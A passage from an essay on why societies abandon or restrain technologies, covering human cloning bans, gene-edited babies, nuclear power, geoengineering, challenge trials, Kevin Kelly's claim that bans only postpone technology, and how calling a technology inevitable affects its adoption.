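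International bodies went further and based their objections on human dignity. In November 1997, UNESCO adopted a non-binding declaration on the human genome that lists reproductive cloning as a practice contrary to human dignity that states should not permit. In January 1998, the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened a binding protocol for signature. It prohibits any attempt to create a person genetically identical to another, living or dead, and has no expiry date. The protocol came into force in 2001, and about two dozen countries have ratified it. Britain and Germany have not, though both forbid reproductive cloning by national law.

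National laws varied a good deal:

- Germany's embryo protection law of 1990 already covered cloning when Dolly was born, with up to five years in prison.
- Japan passed a law in 2000 with a maximum of ten years.
- Britain rushed a ban through Parliament in late 2001 after a court ruled that the existing law on embryos did not cover those made without fertilisation.
- France made reproductive cloning a crime against the human species in 2004, with up to thirty years.

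The British case shows that a law can fail to cover a technology its drafters had not imagined. Parliament had required a licence to create an embryo outside the body, but it had defined an embryo on the assumption that a sperm had fertilised an egg.

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a world treaty banning only reproductive cloning, because nobody in the debate was defending it. Costa Rica, the United States and several dozen other countries insisted on banning research cloning too, because they thought a narrower treaty would imply approval of creating embryos to destroy them. Belgium, Britain, China and others wanted each country to decide about research cloning for itself. In November 2003, the General Assembly's legal committee postponed the matter by 80 votes to 79.

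The General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, Resolution 59/280, adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It asks states to prohibit "all forms of human cloning inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". A government that considers research cloning compatible with dignity can read this as not prohibiting it. Supporters of a total ban had in effect preferred no treaty to a treaty banning only reproductive cloning, which everybody rejected.

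The same dispute blocked a federal law in the United States. The House of Representatives passed a total ban by 265 votes to 162 in July 2001 and another in 2003, but the Senate never voted on either. Some senators wanted a total ban and others wanted to exempt research, and neither group could get the sixty votes that the Senate's rules in practice require. There is still no general federal ban. The FDA, which claimed authority over human cloning in 1998, says that anyone attempting it needs the agency's permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds. No court has tested the agency's claim of authority. More than a dozen states have their own bans. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, pointed out that many countries outside the United States have never forbidden the practice.

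### The arguments

The safety objection persuaded people who otherwise disagreed. A child can't consent to the experiment that produces it, and the animal results make miscarriage, stillbirth and early death likely. One philosophical reply is that cloning does not harm a child who would not otherwise exist, unless the child's life is worse than no life. Derek Parfit called this difficulty the non-identity problem, and it challenges anyone who thinks a wrong must make some particular person worse off. However, it does not excuse the risk to the women involved, and most people would still blame a doctor who deliberately chose a method that often produced sick children when safer ones were available.

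Safety is a temporary objection, though. If the method used to clone monkeys, which replaces the placenta cells, became as reliable as IVF (fertilising an egg in a laboratory), a ban would need another justification.

One moral objection to reproductive cloning concerns the child's identity. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in the 1970s that everyone should be able to discover who they are without knowing how a life with the same genes has already turned out. A cloned girl would know when her original went deaf or became depressed, and her parents might expect her to share the original's talents. Defenders of cloning point to identical twins, who are distinct individuals despite sharing their genes, and who are more alike than a clone and its original because they also share a womb and a childhood. This comparison helps against the fear that a clone and its original would be one person,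 but it is weaker against Jonas's argument because neither twin has lived first. How much weight his argument deserves depends on how parents would treat a cloned child, and there is no evidence about that.

Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher, made the other main objection in his 1997 essay "The Wisdom of Repugnance". He argued that parents who conceive a child accept whoever arrives, whereas cloners choose the child's whole genetic make-up in advance, as a manufacturer chooses a design. In 2002, all the members of the bioethics council he chaired for President George W. Bush opposed cloning to produce children, although they split over cloning for research. Kass's argument is weakened by the fact that parents already choose sperm donors from catalogues and select among IVF embryos. One can reply that these practices are also troubling, but then the objection is no longer specific to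 cloning.

The defence of reproductive cloning appeals to reproductive freedom. The legal scholar John Robertson argued that decisions about having children are so central to a person's life that the state must show serious harm before it interferes. If a man produced no sperm, for example, his wife could carry his clone, and they could raise a child genetically related to him without using another man's sperm. Because Robertson accepted limits that prevent serious harm, his principle gives little support to cloning at the monkeys' rates of loss, but it would give much more if those rates fell. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* warns that arguments from reproductive liberty may gain ground as safety worries diminish. *Pure Cloning* (Takala and Häyry, 2025) examines cloning that involves no genetic improvement, a useful distinction because much of the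 popular fear is about designing superior children.

### Whether anybody wanted it

Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, compared the absence of cloned children to the dog in the Sherlock Holmes story that did nothing in the night. Scientists had grown stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013 and did so again with adult cells in 2014, which raised the question of why nobody had announced a serious attempt to produce a baby.

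A sceptic would say that few people wanted a cloned child. Since the early 1990s doctors have been able to inject a single sperm into an egg, which lets many men with very low sperm counts father children. Donated eggs, sperm and embryos help most other couples. The remaining demand for cloning would come from a small group who care deeply about a genetic tie to their child and have no other way to get it, some bereaved parents, and a few people who would like a copy of themselves.

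Research cloning had also lost its main attraction after Japanese scientists found, in 2006 and 2007, how to turn ordinary body cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells without using eggs. Greely lists this kind of competition among the changes since the first cloning claims. More research on cloned embryos would have improved the methods a fertility clinic needs for reproductive cloning.

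Some people did want to clone humans, however. Mark Hunt, a lawyer and former state legislator in West Virginia, spent about half a million dollars on a Clonaid laboratory because he hoped to clone his son, who had died at ten months old. FDA inspectors visited in 2001, and Hunt agreed not to attempt human cloning in the United States while its legality was unclear. The laboratory was so poorly equipped that the attempt would almost certainly have failed, but the FDA's intervention still stopped a determined customer.

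The trade in cloned pets also suggests that some people would want a copy of someone they have lost. Owners pay around $50,000 to clone a dog, and parents who have lost a child might well pay more. But a company cloning dogs can use dozens of them as surrogates and discard its failures, which no clinic could do with women.

Demand was therefore small but not zero, and it was low partly because of the bans. No respectable clinic could advertise cloning or train its doctors to do it, and couples seldom ask for a treatment that no one offers. The sceptical argument is stronger when applied to supply, because the people who wanted to clone a child lacked the ability and the most capable scientists did not want to. Robert Lanza, whose team cloned embryos from adult cells, called the cloned monkeys of 2018 a breakthrough that overcame "the last major hurdle in the field", according to Genetic Literacy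 Project's *Broken barrier* (2018). The scientists who produced the monkeys said they had no intention of cloning people.

Human cloning is barely a case of restraint if restraint requires that someone able to pursue a technology still wants to. But while airlines lacked interest in Concorde for commercial reasons, capable scientists avoided cloning a child because many of them thought it was wrong and all of them knew it would end their careers. Moral disapproval stopped the technology by keeping competent people out of it, and the laws added more serious consequences for ignoring that disapproval. The bans have been easy to uphold so far because nobody has yet offered a method that works.

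### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable the gene CCR5, because most strains of HIV need its product to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV. Washing the sperm already prevents a father from infecting an embryo, so the editing met no medical need. Some of the changes did not match the natural mutation that protects people from HIV, and their long-term effects are unknown.

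Scientists had rejected the birth of gene-edited babies almost as widely as that of cloned ones. In 2015, a conference of leading researchers declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed. Why did someone break this norm and not the one against cloning?

The biggest difference between embryo editing and cloning is feasibility. An edited embryo begins with an egg and a sperm, so it develops about as well as any other IVF embryo, and CRISPR is cheap enough for one small team. He Jiankui needed a handful of couples, whereas a cloner would need dozens of women and would have to explain the dead babies. Editing also promised scientific prestige, since many respected people thought it might one day prevent inherited disease.

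The norm was also less firm. In 2017 the American National Academies had concluded that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict supervision and if there was no reasonable alternative. He treated the report as encouragement, though his project plainly failed its conditions. Nobody could have found similar encouragement for cloning in an official report. Still, a flat ban might not have stopped him, because he was willing to deceive the people who supervised him. He and two collaborators forged ethics documents, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*.

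In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for illegal medical practice. A third edited child had been born by then. China's rules had carried no specific criminal penalty for what he did, so in 2021 the government amended the criminal code. Anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can now go to prison for up to seven years.

Interest in editing embryos continued after He Jiankui's punishment. He at first sounded repentant after his release in 2022, but by August 2025 he was vowing to resume the work, according to Stein (2025). That month the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, who had briefly been married to him, announced an embryo-editing company called Manhattan Project. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency". Another American start-up, Preventive, has looked for places with looser rules, including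 the United Arab Emirates, though its founder says it is still doing laboratory research.

Since 2015 the US Congress has forbidden the FDA to consider applications to create babies from embryos with inheritable genetic changes. Congress has to renew this clause in its spending laws, so opponents could end the ban by leaving it out. By September 2026 Tie was running a New York company, Origin Genomics, which hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks, according to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein 2026). She had already told the *Guardian* that "There is no way to stop this" (Kleeman 2026, *‘There is no way to stop this’*). No edited births beyond He's three have been confirmed in the eight years since his announcement, a long pause for a procedure that one small team managed in secret. Companies with investors are now openly preparing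 to end that pause.

### Cloning proposals in 2025 and 2026

Nobody comparable is openly preparing to clone a child, and the nearest thing is a proposal for human bodies without minds. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that John Schloendorn, founder of the Californian start-up R3 Bio, had pitched "brainless clones" as a source of spare organs and had speculated about moving a person's brain into a younger cloned body. Publicly, the company, whose investors include the billionaire Tim Draper, says it is developing monkey "organ sacks" that cannot feel, as an alternative to animal testing. Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones* reports that R3 Bio called any allegation that it intends to create human clones "categorically false". The article also mentions a 2023 letter, signed by Schloendorn, that discussed "body replacement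 cloning".

People also use "cloned" more loosely. In July 2026 Bryan Johnson, a wealthy campaigner for longer life, said he had cloned himself "as a newborn" and that some people would see this as "the inevitable future of health". Landymore (2026), in *Bryan Johnson Says He’s Cloned Himself “As a Newborn”*, explains that Johnson had only had some of his adult cells turned into stem cells, the method that made research cloning less attractive twenty years ago.

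A brainless clone would change the moral argument more than the science. It would have no identity to burden and could not suffer, so neither Jonas's objection nor the worry about a sick child would apply. Kass's objection would apply fully, because the body would exist only as a supply of parts. A woman would also have to carry it, with rates of loss something like those in monkeys, unless someone invents an artificial womb. Existing laws may already cover brainless clones. Britain forbids placing any cloned embryo in a woman, whatever the purpose. California, where R3 Bio is based, defines reproductive cloning as creating a human fetus almost genetically identical to a person already born, and the definition does not require the fetus to have a brain.

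## The conditions under which restraint held

Human cloning is the only one of the five technologies that governments refused mainly because they thought it was wrong. Food irradiation never stopped.

| | Supersonic airliners | Nuclear-powered aircraft | Peaceful nuclear explosions | Food irradiation | Human reproductive cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Governments | Governments | Governments, with some gas companies | Army and atomic agencies, then processors | Private clients and a sect |
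| Who would have kept the benefit | Manufacturers, airlines, richer travellers | Air forces and contractors | Gas producers, canal owners, weapons laboratories | Fruit exporters; for meat, mostly the public | The client and the doctor |
| Who bore the harm | People under the route | Aircrew, people near a crash | Neighbours and gas customers | Few people, if the safety agencies are right | The child and the women carrying the pregnancies |
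| Substitute | Ordinary jets | Missiles and tankers | Fracturing, ordinary digging | Steam, acid sprays, cooking | Sperm injection, donated eggs and sperm |
| Decision point | Yearly vote in the US; no exit clause in the Anglo-French treaty | Defence budget | Agency budgets, test ban treaties | Food approvals | National laws, licences for clinics |
| Could outsiders detect it? | Yes, by ear | Partly, from its exhaust | Yes, but not its purpose | Only by laboratory test | Only by DNA test |
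| Moral meaning | Noise for many, speed for a few | Little | Close to the bomb | Faint link to nuclear weapons | Contrary to human dignity |
| Has the stop lasted? | None in service since 2003; new designs in testing | Yes for crewed aircraft; Russia has tested a missile | Since 1988 | Never a full stop; growing in Asia | Yes, as far as anyone knows |

With only five cases, one could argue that almost any row explains the outcomes. Even if each of the eight features were a plain yes or no, there would be 2^8 = 256 possible combinations. Comparisons within one technology are better evidence because the physics is the same.

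### Who could keep the benefit

The simplest economic explanation is that a technology stops when its developer can't keep enough of the benefit to cover the cost. The share the developer keeps, as profit or power, is called value capture. If B is the total benefit, s the developer's share and C the cost, the developer has a reason to continue when

s × B > C

A technology can be worth a great deal to the world and still fail this test because its adopters capture only a small share of that value (s). Irradiation is profitable for mango exporters, who keep the proceeds of a new market, but not for most meat packers, because the people it saves from illness don't pay them for it.

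A lack of practical or commercial value is not enough to stop a technology if a government is paying for it. Britain and France built Concorde but never recovered its development cost, and Russia is building a nuclear-powered missile whose main appeal may be prestige. Private firms are more predictable about dropping such projects. After Congress withdrew funding for the American supersonic airliner, no company used its own money to finish it.

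Societies sometimes give up technologies they cannot replace. The Soviet Union could put out some gas well fires only with nuclear explosions, but it stopped using them when it suspended weapons tests. It had used the method only five times in 23 years, so it lost little by stopping.

### Three cases where more was at stake

AI Impacts has studied three technologies with larger benefits than any of the five. One is nuclear power. Another is solar geoengineering, which here means spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. The last is vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a newer title for Korzekwa's 2023 essay, draws lessons from these studies, which are by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. A summary page from AI Impacts gives the benefit forgone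 to the nearest power of ten or so:

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated benefit forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Solar geoengineering | Large countries, global bodies | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Covid-19 challenge trials | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, once |

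Germany's nuclear figures are the firmest, because Germany closed reactors that were already running. They supplied about a fifth of its electricity in 2010. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Angela Merkel's government decided to close them all, and the last three shut in April 2023. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), AI Impacts' study of nuclear power, cites an estimate that closing half of them raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. In return, Germany saved about $0.2 billion a year in nuclear waste and accident risk. The power companies could have kept much of the benefit of running the reactors, and they sued. In 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion. Of the five cases, this one shows most clearly that a society can stop a profitable technology whose owners want to continue.

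The American estimate is weaker. It assumes that reactors replace coal for a fifth of the country's electricity and that under lighter regulation they cost $20 less per megawatt-hour:

0.2 × 4 billion MWh × $20 = $16 billion a year

The saving is close to zero compared with natural gas, according to the study, and by 2022 gas already produced twice as much American electricity as coal. Replacing gas would still prevent perhaps 2,000 deaths a year and a good deal of carbon dioxide emissions, but no power company would be paid for either benefit.

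Geoengineering has the widest gap between what the world might gain and what any one party could keep. Heninger's companion study, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, at most 1% of the global benefit. A single large country might make a net gain of about $10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself as cheaply with levees, and an oil company would gain little and get terrible publicity.

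The trillions also depend on the method working about as well as its supporters hope. According to Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026), climate models consistently project that the particles would start to cool the planet within months, but for some regions their projections differ even on whether rainfall would rise or fall.

Challenge trials could have shortened the testing of Covid-19 vaccines, but the first one began only after several vaccines had passed ordinary trials. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports an estimate that early challenge trials would have brought approval forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. The higher figure is eight times the lower, so the estimate seems to assume that each month saves the same number of years. But doses were scarce in the first months, and earlier approval saves few lives when there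 are few doses to give. Researchers would also have needed time to prepare a suitable dose of the virus.

AI Impacts acknowledges that in all three cases it isn't clear who could have captured the value, so the temptation may have been nearer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Pfizer, for example, would probably have sold about as many doses even if its vaccine had arrived two months sooner. The essay calls this uncertainty about value the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance. That doubt is fair for geoengineering and challenge trials but much weaker for Germany.

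### What had changed by 2026

Support for nuclear power has partly recovered. Belgium and Taiwan were phasing it out when AI Impacts published its study. Belgium's parliament repealed the phase-out law in May 2025, the same month that Taiwan shut its last reactor. Italy's cabinet approved a bill that year to allow new plants. In the United States, technology companies have begun signing long contracts for nuclear electricity to run data centres, including one that would reopen the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, a campaign document, criticizes the revival for almost exclusively serving AI's demand for power. If so, the revival is good evidence that value capture matters, since the reactors' safety record and carbon emissions had barely changed, but a customer had appeared who would pay for a steady supply.

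The restraint on geoengineering is weakening faster. AI Impacts reported in 2023 that neither of two attempts at outdoor experiments since 2010 had gone ahead. DW counts two small ones completed since 2008, in Russia and Britain, as well as others in Britain and Sweden that the organisers cancelled after protests. Since then:

- Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has given researchers £57 million for 26 projects running from 2026 to 2029, a few of them outdoors, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*.
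- Stardust, a start-up developing reflective particles, has raised $75 million and hopes to sell to governments, as Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports.
- More than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik in October 2026 for a three-day summit on deliberate intervention in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

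Stardust needs a government to pay on everyone's behalf because a company cannot charge individuals for a cooler planet. Make Sunsets, a much smaller firm, has instead tried selling "cooling credits" to companies and individuals. By DW's count, it had released 213 balloons of sulphur dioxide, a trivial amount, but its releases led Mexico to announce a ban.

Some US states are adopting legal bans on solar geoengineering as the informal ones weaken. SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* (2026) shows that politicians in 37 states and in Congress have proposed bans since 2023, but few have passed. A University of Houston report, summarised in Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026), found that three states had adopted one. In the latest session, legislators in 29 states introduced 70 such bills and passed one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories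 Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*. At the UN Environment Assembly, countries have proposed two resolutions on the subject and adopted neither.

### Votes, rules and blame

A small group can stop a technology more easily if its consent is required at some point. France and Italy show how much the form of that decision matters. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government announced a huge reactor programme without a public or parliamentary debate. France had large anti-nuclear protests too, but the protesters had no chance to vote the programme down, and reactors now supply about 70 per cent of the country's electricity. Italians voted on nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine, and again in 2011, three months after Fukushima. The anti-nuclear side won with 70 to 80 per cent of the vote in 1987 and 94 per cent in 2011. Italy has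 given up less than it might seem, however, because it buys a lot of electricity from France.

Unlike Concorde, Boeing's supersonic airliner programme needed a yearly vote in Congress. But a decision point won't stop a technology if the person who controls it wants the technology. In 1969, for example, Nixon continued the American programme against the advice of both his reviews.

Technologies can also slow down without anyone deciding that they should. No American government banned new nuclear reactors, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. AI Impacts could not establish whether opponents intended this result or regulators had no reason to care about cost.

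One reason they might not care is an asymmetry of blame. A regulator who approves something harmful gets the blame, but one who approves something useful gets little credit, and hardly anyone notices a good thing that never received approval. Suppose a product has a probability p of causing a scandal, that a scandal would bring the regulator blame B, and that success would bring credit K. Approval is in the regulator's interest only if

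p < K / (B + K)

If a regulator gets 99 times as much blame for a scandal as credit for a success, it has an incentive to refuse anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of a scandal, however many lives it would save. AI Impacts thinks this helps explain the rarity of challenge trials, which need approval from ethics boards that gain nothing from a faster vaccine.

The five cases add an important condition, that the regulator must not also promote the technology. The FAA managed the supersonic airliner programme and relaxed the limits whenever Boeing missed them. The AEC, responsible for nuclear safety, planned to blast a harbour out of the Alaskan coast. The FDA, by contrast, had no stake in irradiated bacon and withdrew its approval because the animal studies were poor. The weight given to the harm of delay can also change. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists made the FDA's delays a scandal,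 and the agency began approving some drugs faster.

Slow deployment can then make a technology less attractive, because manufacturers usually get cheaper at making something as they make more of it. If C₁ is the cost of the first unit, the cost of the Nth is roughly

C(N) = C₁ × N^(−b)

where b measures how fast the makers learn. Where each doubling cuts costs by a fifth, an industry that has built only an eighth as much as it would have done has missed three doublings, and its costs are about twice what they might have been (1/0.8³ ≈ 1.95). AI Impacts argues that opponents of nuclear power slowed this learning and so kept reactors expensive.

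Lack of building experience can only partly explain the high cost of reactors. According to the same study, construction costs have risen since 1970 in most countries, including some that kept building. South Korea is the exception, with costs about a quarter of those in the United States, which suggests that repeating one design under stable rules matters at least as much as the number of reactors built. The argument fits supersonic airliners better, since no manufacturer has built a second generation and learned from it.

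Bans can last even when violations are hard to detect, contrary to another common claim. Detection seems to have mattered in the phase-out of CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of these gases had risen although countries had agreed to stop making it. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then dropped. A clinic could hide a cloned embryo more easily than a factory could hide a gas, but bans on cloning have held because so few people are both willing and able to break them.

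### Taboos, scientists and accidents

Restraint does not require moral disapproval. The nuclear-powered bomber project ended even though nobody thought the aircraft was more immoral than an ordinary bomber carrying hydrogen bombs. The more interesting claim is that moral disapproval is enough for restraint, so that a technology that becomes unthinkable stays abandoned whatever benefits it offers.

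Until 2006, climate scientists avoided publishing on geoengineering, and one or two papers appeared each year. That year Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning chemist, published an essay calling for research, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. AI Impacts concludes that scientists have unusual influence over a technology while it is young, because the field is small and politicians defer to it. The same influence can end a taboo, and Crutzen's essay helped end this one. But the essay probably did less than the growing evidence that countries would not cut emissions fast enough, since Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes the subject as staying on the fringes for several more years.

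Scientists don't always use their influence to urge caution. The push for a peaceful nuclear explosions programme began with bomb designers, though biologists were among its earliest critics.

The taboo against IVF also did not last. Many religious leaders and some scientists condemned it before the first birth in 1978, and the American government declined to fund research on it. Clinics opened with private money, and most of the public objection faded once healthy children were born. Human cloning has never produced a healthy child, so the bans on it have not yet faced a similar shift in public opinion.

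AI Impacts also noticed that opponents keep citing old incidents. People who object to challenge trials still bring up the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, although the officials did not infect them. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is hard to say whether these memories cause the opposition or only give it examples. The timing suggests a real effect in Italy and Germany, which decided against nuclear power within months of an accident. But Ukraine, where Chernobyl stands, stopped building reactors in 1990, lifted the moratorium three years later and went on to get about half its electricity from nuclear power. It was short of fuel and money, and it already had reactors. An accident seems to stop a technology only where people can manage without it.

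### Maas's three features

In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas names three features that seem to have helped states or institutions to give up a technology on their own:

1. Development was long and uncertain, with no profitable products along the way.
2. One institution firmly owned the work.
3. The public disliked the technology.

The American supersonic airliner and the American programme of peaceful nuclear explosions both meet all three conditions. But Concorde meets them nearly as well and still carried passengers for 27 years, so the conditions don't reliably predict restraint. Concorde had no profitable early version, two governments controlled it, and residents and campaigners in Britain, France and New York objected to its noise.

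Profitable related products can preserve the skills and machines a technology needs until somebody wants it. Chinese food companies irradiate food by renting time on accelerators that other firms built to sterilise medical devices. Boom Supersonic hopes that selling generators to data centres will support its airliner engine. Restraint can still hold when such products exist, since firms have made money from cloned pets and cattle for years without anybody producing a cloned child.

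A single owner can stop a project with one decision, but can also give it the steady direction it needs to succeed, as Admiral Rickover did with the nuclear submarine. The Air Force and the AEC shared control of the nuclear aircraft project and kept changing its purpose. If one determined institution had owned the project, the aircraft might have made an experimental flight before missiles made it pointless.

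Public aversion matters most where the public has a say. It did little to slow the Soviet nuclear explosions while they were secret. It was decisive for human cloning because the doctors and scientists who would have had to do the work shared it.

### Do bans only postpone?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks that no conditions stop a technology for good. For *The Futility of Prohibition* (2006), an essay on his blog The Technium, he looked for every large-scale official ban on a specific technology by a nation, culture or religious group in the past thousand years. He found about forty. A handful lasted for centuries, such as China's ban on ocean-going exploration ships, but most ended in about the time the technology would have taken to become obsolete anyway. Recent bans were shorter. Kelly concluded that prohibitions are "in effect postponements", and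 that they fail in particular against technologies people consider morally wrong.

Kelly's 2010 book *What Technology Wants* adds examples of technologies that survived local bans because people used them elsewhere. Florence forbade its bankers to use Arabic numerals in 1299, while the rest of Italy adopted them. Some countries outlawed genetically modified crops, but the area planted with them worldwide was growing by 9 per cent a year. Kelly allowed one possible exception, nuclear warheads, which had fallen from 65,000 in 1986 to about 20,000 when he wrote and now number about 12,000.

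Kevin Kelly is right that a local ban seldom ends a technology. West Germany's 1959 ban on food irradiation did not stop other countries from using it. But his evidence that bans are getting shorter is flawed, because his chart includes only bans that had ended by 2006. A ban from 1970 could appear on it only if it had lasted 36 years or less. Suppose that in every century half of all bans last 20 years and half last 200. By 2006, both kinds of ban from 1500 have ended, and their average length is 110 years. Of the bans from 1900, only the 20-year ones have ended, so the average is 20. The chart would show bans getting shorter even though their actual lengths had not changed.

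Kelly omits some of the most important bans. The treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere has been in force since 1963, and nobody has carried out such a test since 1980. The American ban on supersonic flight over land is 53 years old, and the FAA did not propose replacing it until 30 June 2026, according to *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026). Some of the durations Kelly gives are also doubtful. He gives the length of Japan's gun ban as one century in his essay and three in his book, but Japanese villagers owned guns throughout.

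Forty bans in a thousand years may also mean that governments seldom try to ban technologies, in which case the count wouldn't show how often they succeed. The growth rates Kelly reported haven't lasted either. He reported nuclear power increasing by 2 per cent a year, but the world's reactors produced barely more electricity in 2024 than in 2006. The area under genetically modified crops has grown much more slowly since the mid-2010s. A critic in The New Atlantis argued that Kelly shows only that most people won't opt out of new technology, which leaves open how many should.

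Many bans aim to limit the use of a technology rather than eliminate it. *Bring on the Technology Bans* (Toyama, 2019) cites Oakland, California, which that year became the third American city to forbid its own departments to use facial recognition. The ban succeeds if Oakland's police don't use the software, even if every other police force buys it.

Cloning is the clearest challenge to Kelly's claim about moral bans. Germany's ban on human cloning is 36 years old, and no cloned child is known to exist anywhere. Kelly could reply only that one will still be born eventually.

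A postponement can also be enough. Kelly himself accepts that a better replacement may turn up during the delay. Colorado's voters made nuclear gas wells impractical in 1974, and by the time gas from dense rock became a large industry, companies were extracting it by hydraulic fracturing. Opponents of research cloning won less than they wanted, but within ten years of Dolly's announcement scientists could make stem cells similar to embryonic ones without using an embryo.

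## Whether calling a technology inevitable changes what happens

Kevin Kelly's claim that bans only postpone a technology implies that the technology is inevitable. A legislator who believed it would have less reason to vote for a ban, so the claim could help make itself true. Calling a technology inevitable might bring in money and allies, persuade opponents to give up, or provoke people into resisting. The first two effects would help the technology and the third would hinder it, so evidence for one of them doesn't establish the overall effect.

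Many historians assume that calling a technology inevitable has some effect. Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, quoted in Technology and Society, allowed that technology may not drive history, but argued that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". Those consequences are hard to distinguish from what would have happened anyway.

### How a prediction attracts backers

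The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank can't pay its depositors, they rush to take out their money, and the bank becomes unable to pay.

A prediction about a technology can work like the rumour if success depends on how many others join. Suppose a firm must spend I to enter a new industry and would gain G if enough other firms entered too. If it puts the chance of that at q, it enters when

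q × G > I

A confident prediction that a technology is inevitable makes each firm expect more of its rivals to enter the market. If every firm believes the prediction, they all enter, and it comes true. But predictions have much less effect on the technology's own costs and benefits. In Merton's example of a bank run, the bank stayed open only as long as depositors trusted it, whereas public belief in a supersonic airliner doesn't change how much fuel it burns.

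The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente studied how such predictions work in research policy, and his 1993 book *Promising Technology* helped found the sociology of expectations. He described how a promise turns into a requirement. Scientists promise results to get funds, and a ministry or company puts the promise on its agenda. Competitors conclude that they can't risk missing out, and the scientists then have to deliver what they promised. One of his examples is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady pace. Chipmakers and their suppliers planned their work around the forecast because each expected the others to keep up with it.

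The American supersonic airliner went through the early stages of this process. Pan American's options on Concorde helped persuade Kennedy to start a programme, and by the late 1960s 26 airlines had reserved places in the queue for 122 of the American aircraft. The reservations committed the airlines to very little, but supporters could cite them as evidence of demand. But to get the money, Kennedy had to say how heavy, loud and expensive the aircraft would be, and critics could later measure it against his figures.

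### How it discourages opponents, or provokes them

Paul Leonardi, who studies technology in organisations, wrote in 2008 about a "discourse of inevitability" among managers. When a company installs new software, the effect on people's work depends on many choices, such as who can see the data and whose job changes. Managers often present the result as something the software requires, so employees who might have challenged a manager's decision see little point in objecting. Leonardi and Michele Jackson had already described this kind of talk in corporate mergers and called its effect discursive closure, meaning that a subject stops being open to discussion.

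Calling a technology inevitable can help it go ahead even when people dislike it, as long as they think objecting is useless. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) describes a US senator who dismissed a pause in AI development because he didn't think it would happen.

The critic L. M. Sacasas, who wrote the blog The Frailest Thing, named a cruder version of the inevitability claim the Borg Complex, after the *Star Trek* aliens who tell their victims that resistance is futile. The symptoms he listed include using "Luddite" as a casual insult, treating caution as nostalgia, and predicting a bleak future for anyone who refuses to adapt. Opponents hear that they can't win and that they should be embarrassed to try.

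Senator Barry Goldwater defended the supersonic airliner in much this way. *The Supersonic Transport* quotes him accusing the airliner's scientific critics of scare tactics, which he said some of them had also used against the hydrogen bomb and a dam in the Grand Canyon. He meant to show that they objected to everything useful. But the objectors had won one of the fights he cited, since Congress blocked dams in the Grand Canyon in 1968.

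The idea that such claims can instead provoke resistance draws on the psychologist Jack Brehm's theory of reactance. He argued in 1966 that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom value it more and try to get it back. *Reactance and future narratives*, an unsigned page of notes, applies this to predictions, arguing that people push back against a future they hear as an order but not against one they have absorbed as background knowledge.

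The organised campaign against the American supersonic airliner doesn't seem to owe much to either effect. William Shurcliff became interested after reading an article about the sonic boom by Bo Lundberg, a Swedish aeronautical expert, so he was responding to information about the aircraft. Years of official confidence didn't put him off, and other people wanted to help. He and a few others spent $7,000 on two half-page advertisements in the *New York Times*, and one anonymous reader sent $10,000. However, anyone discouraged by talk of inevitability would have left no record.

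### Experiments on likely and certain outcomes

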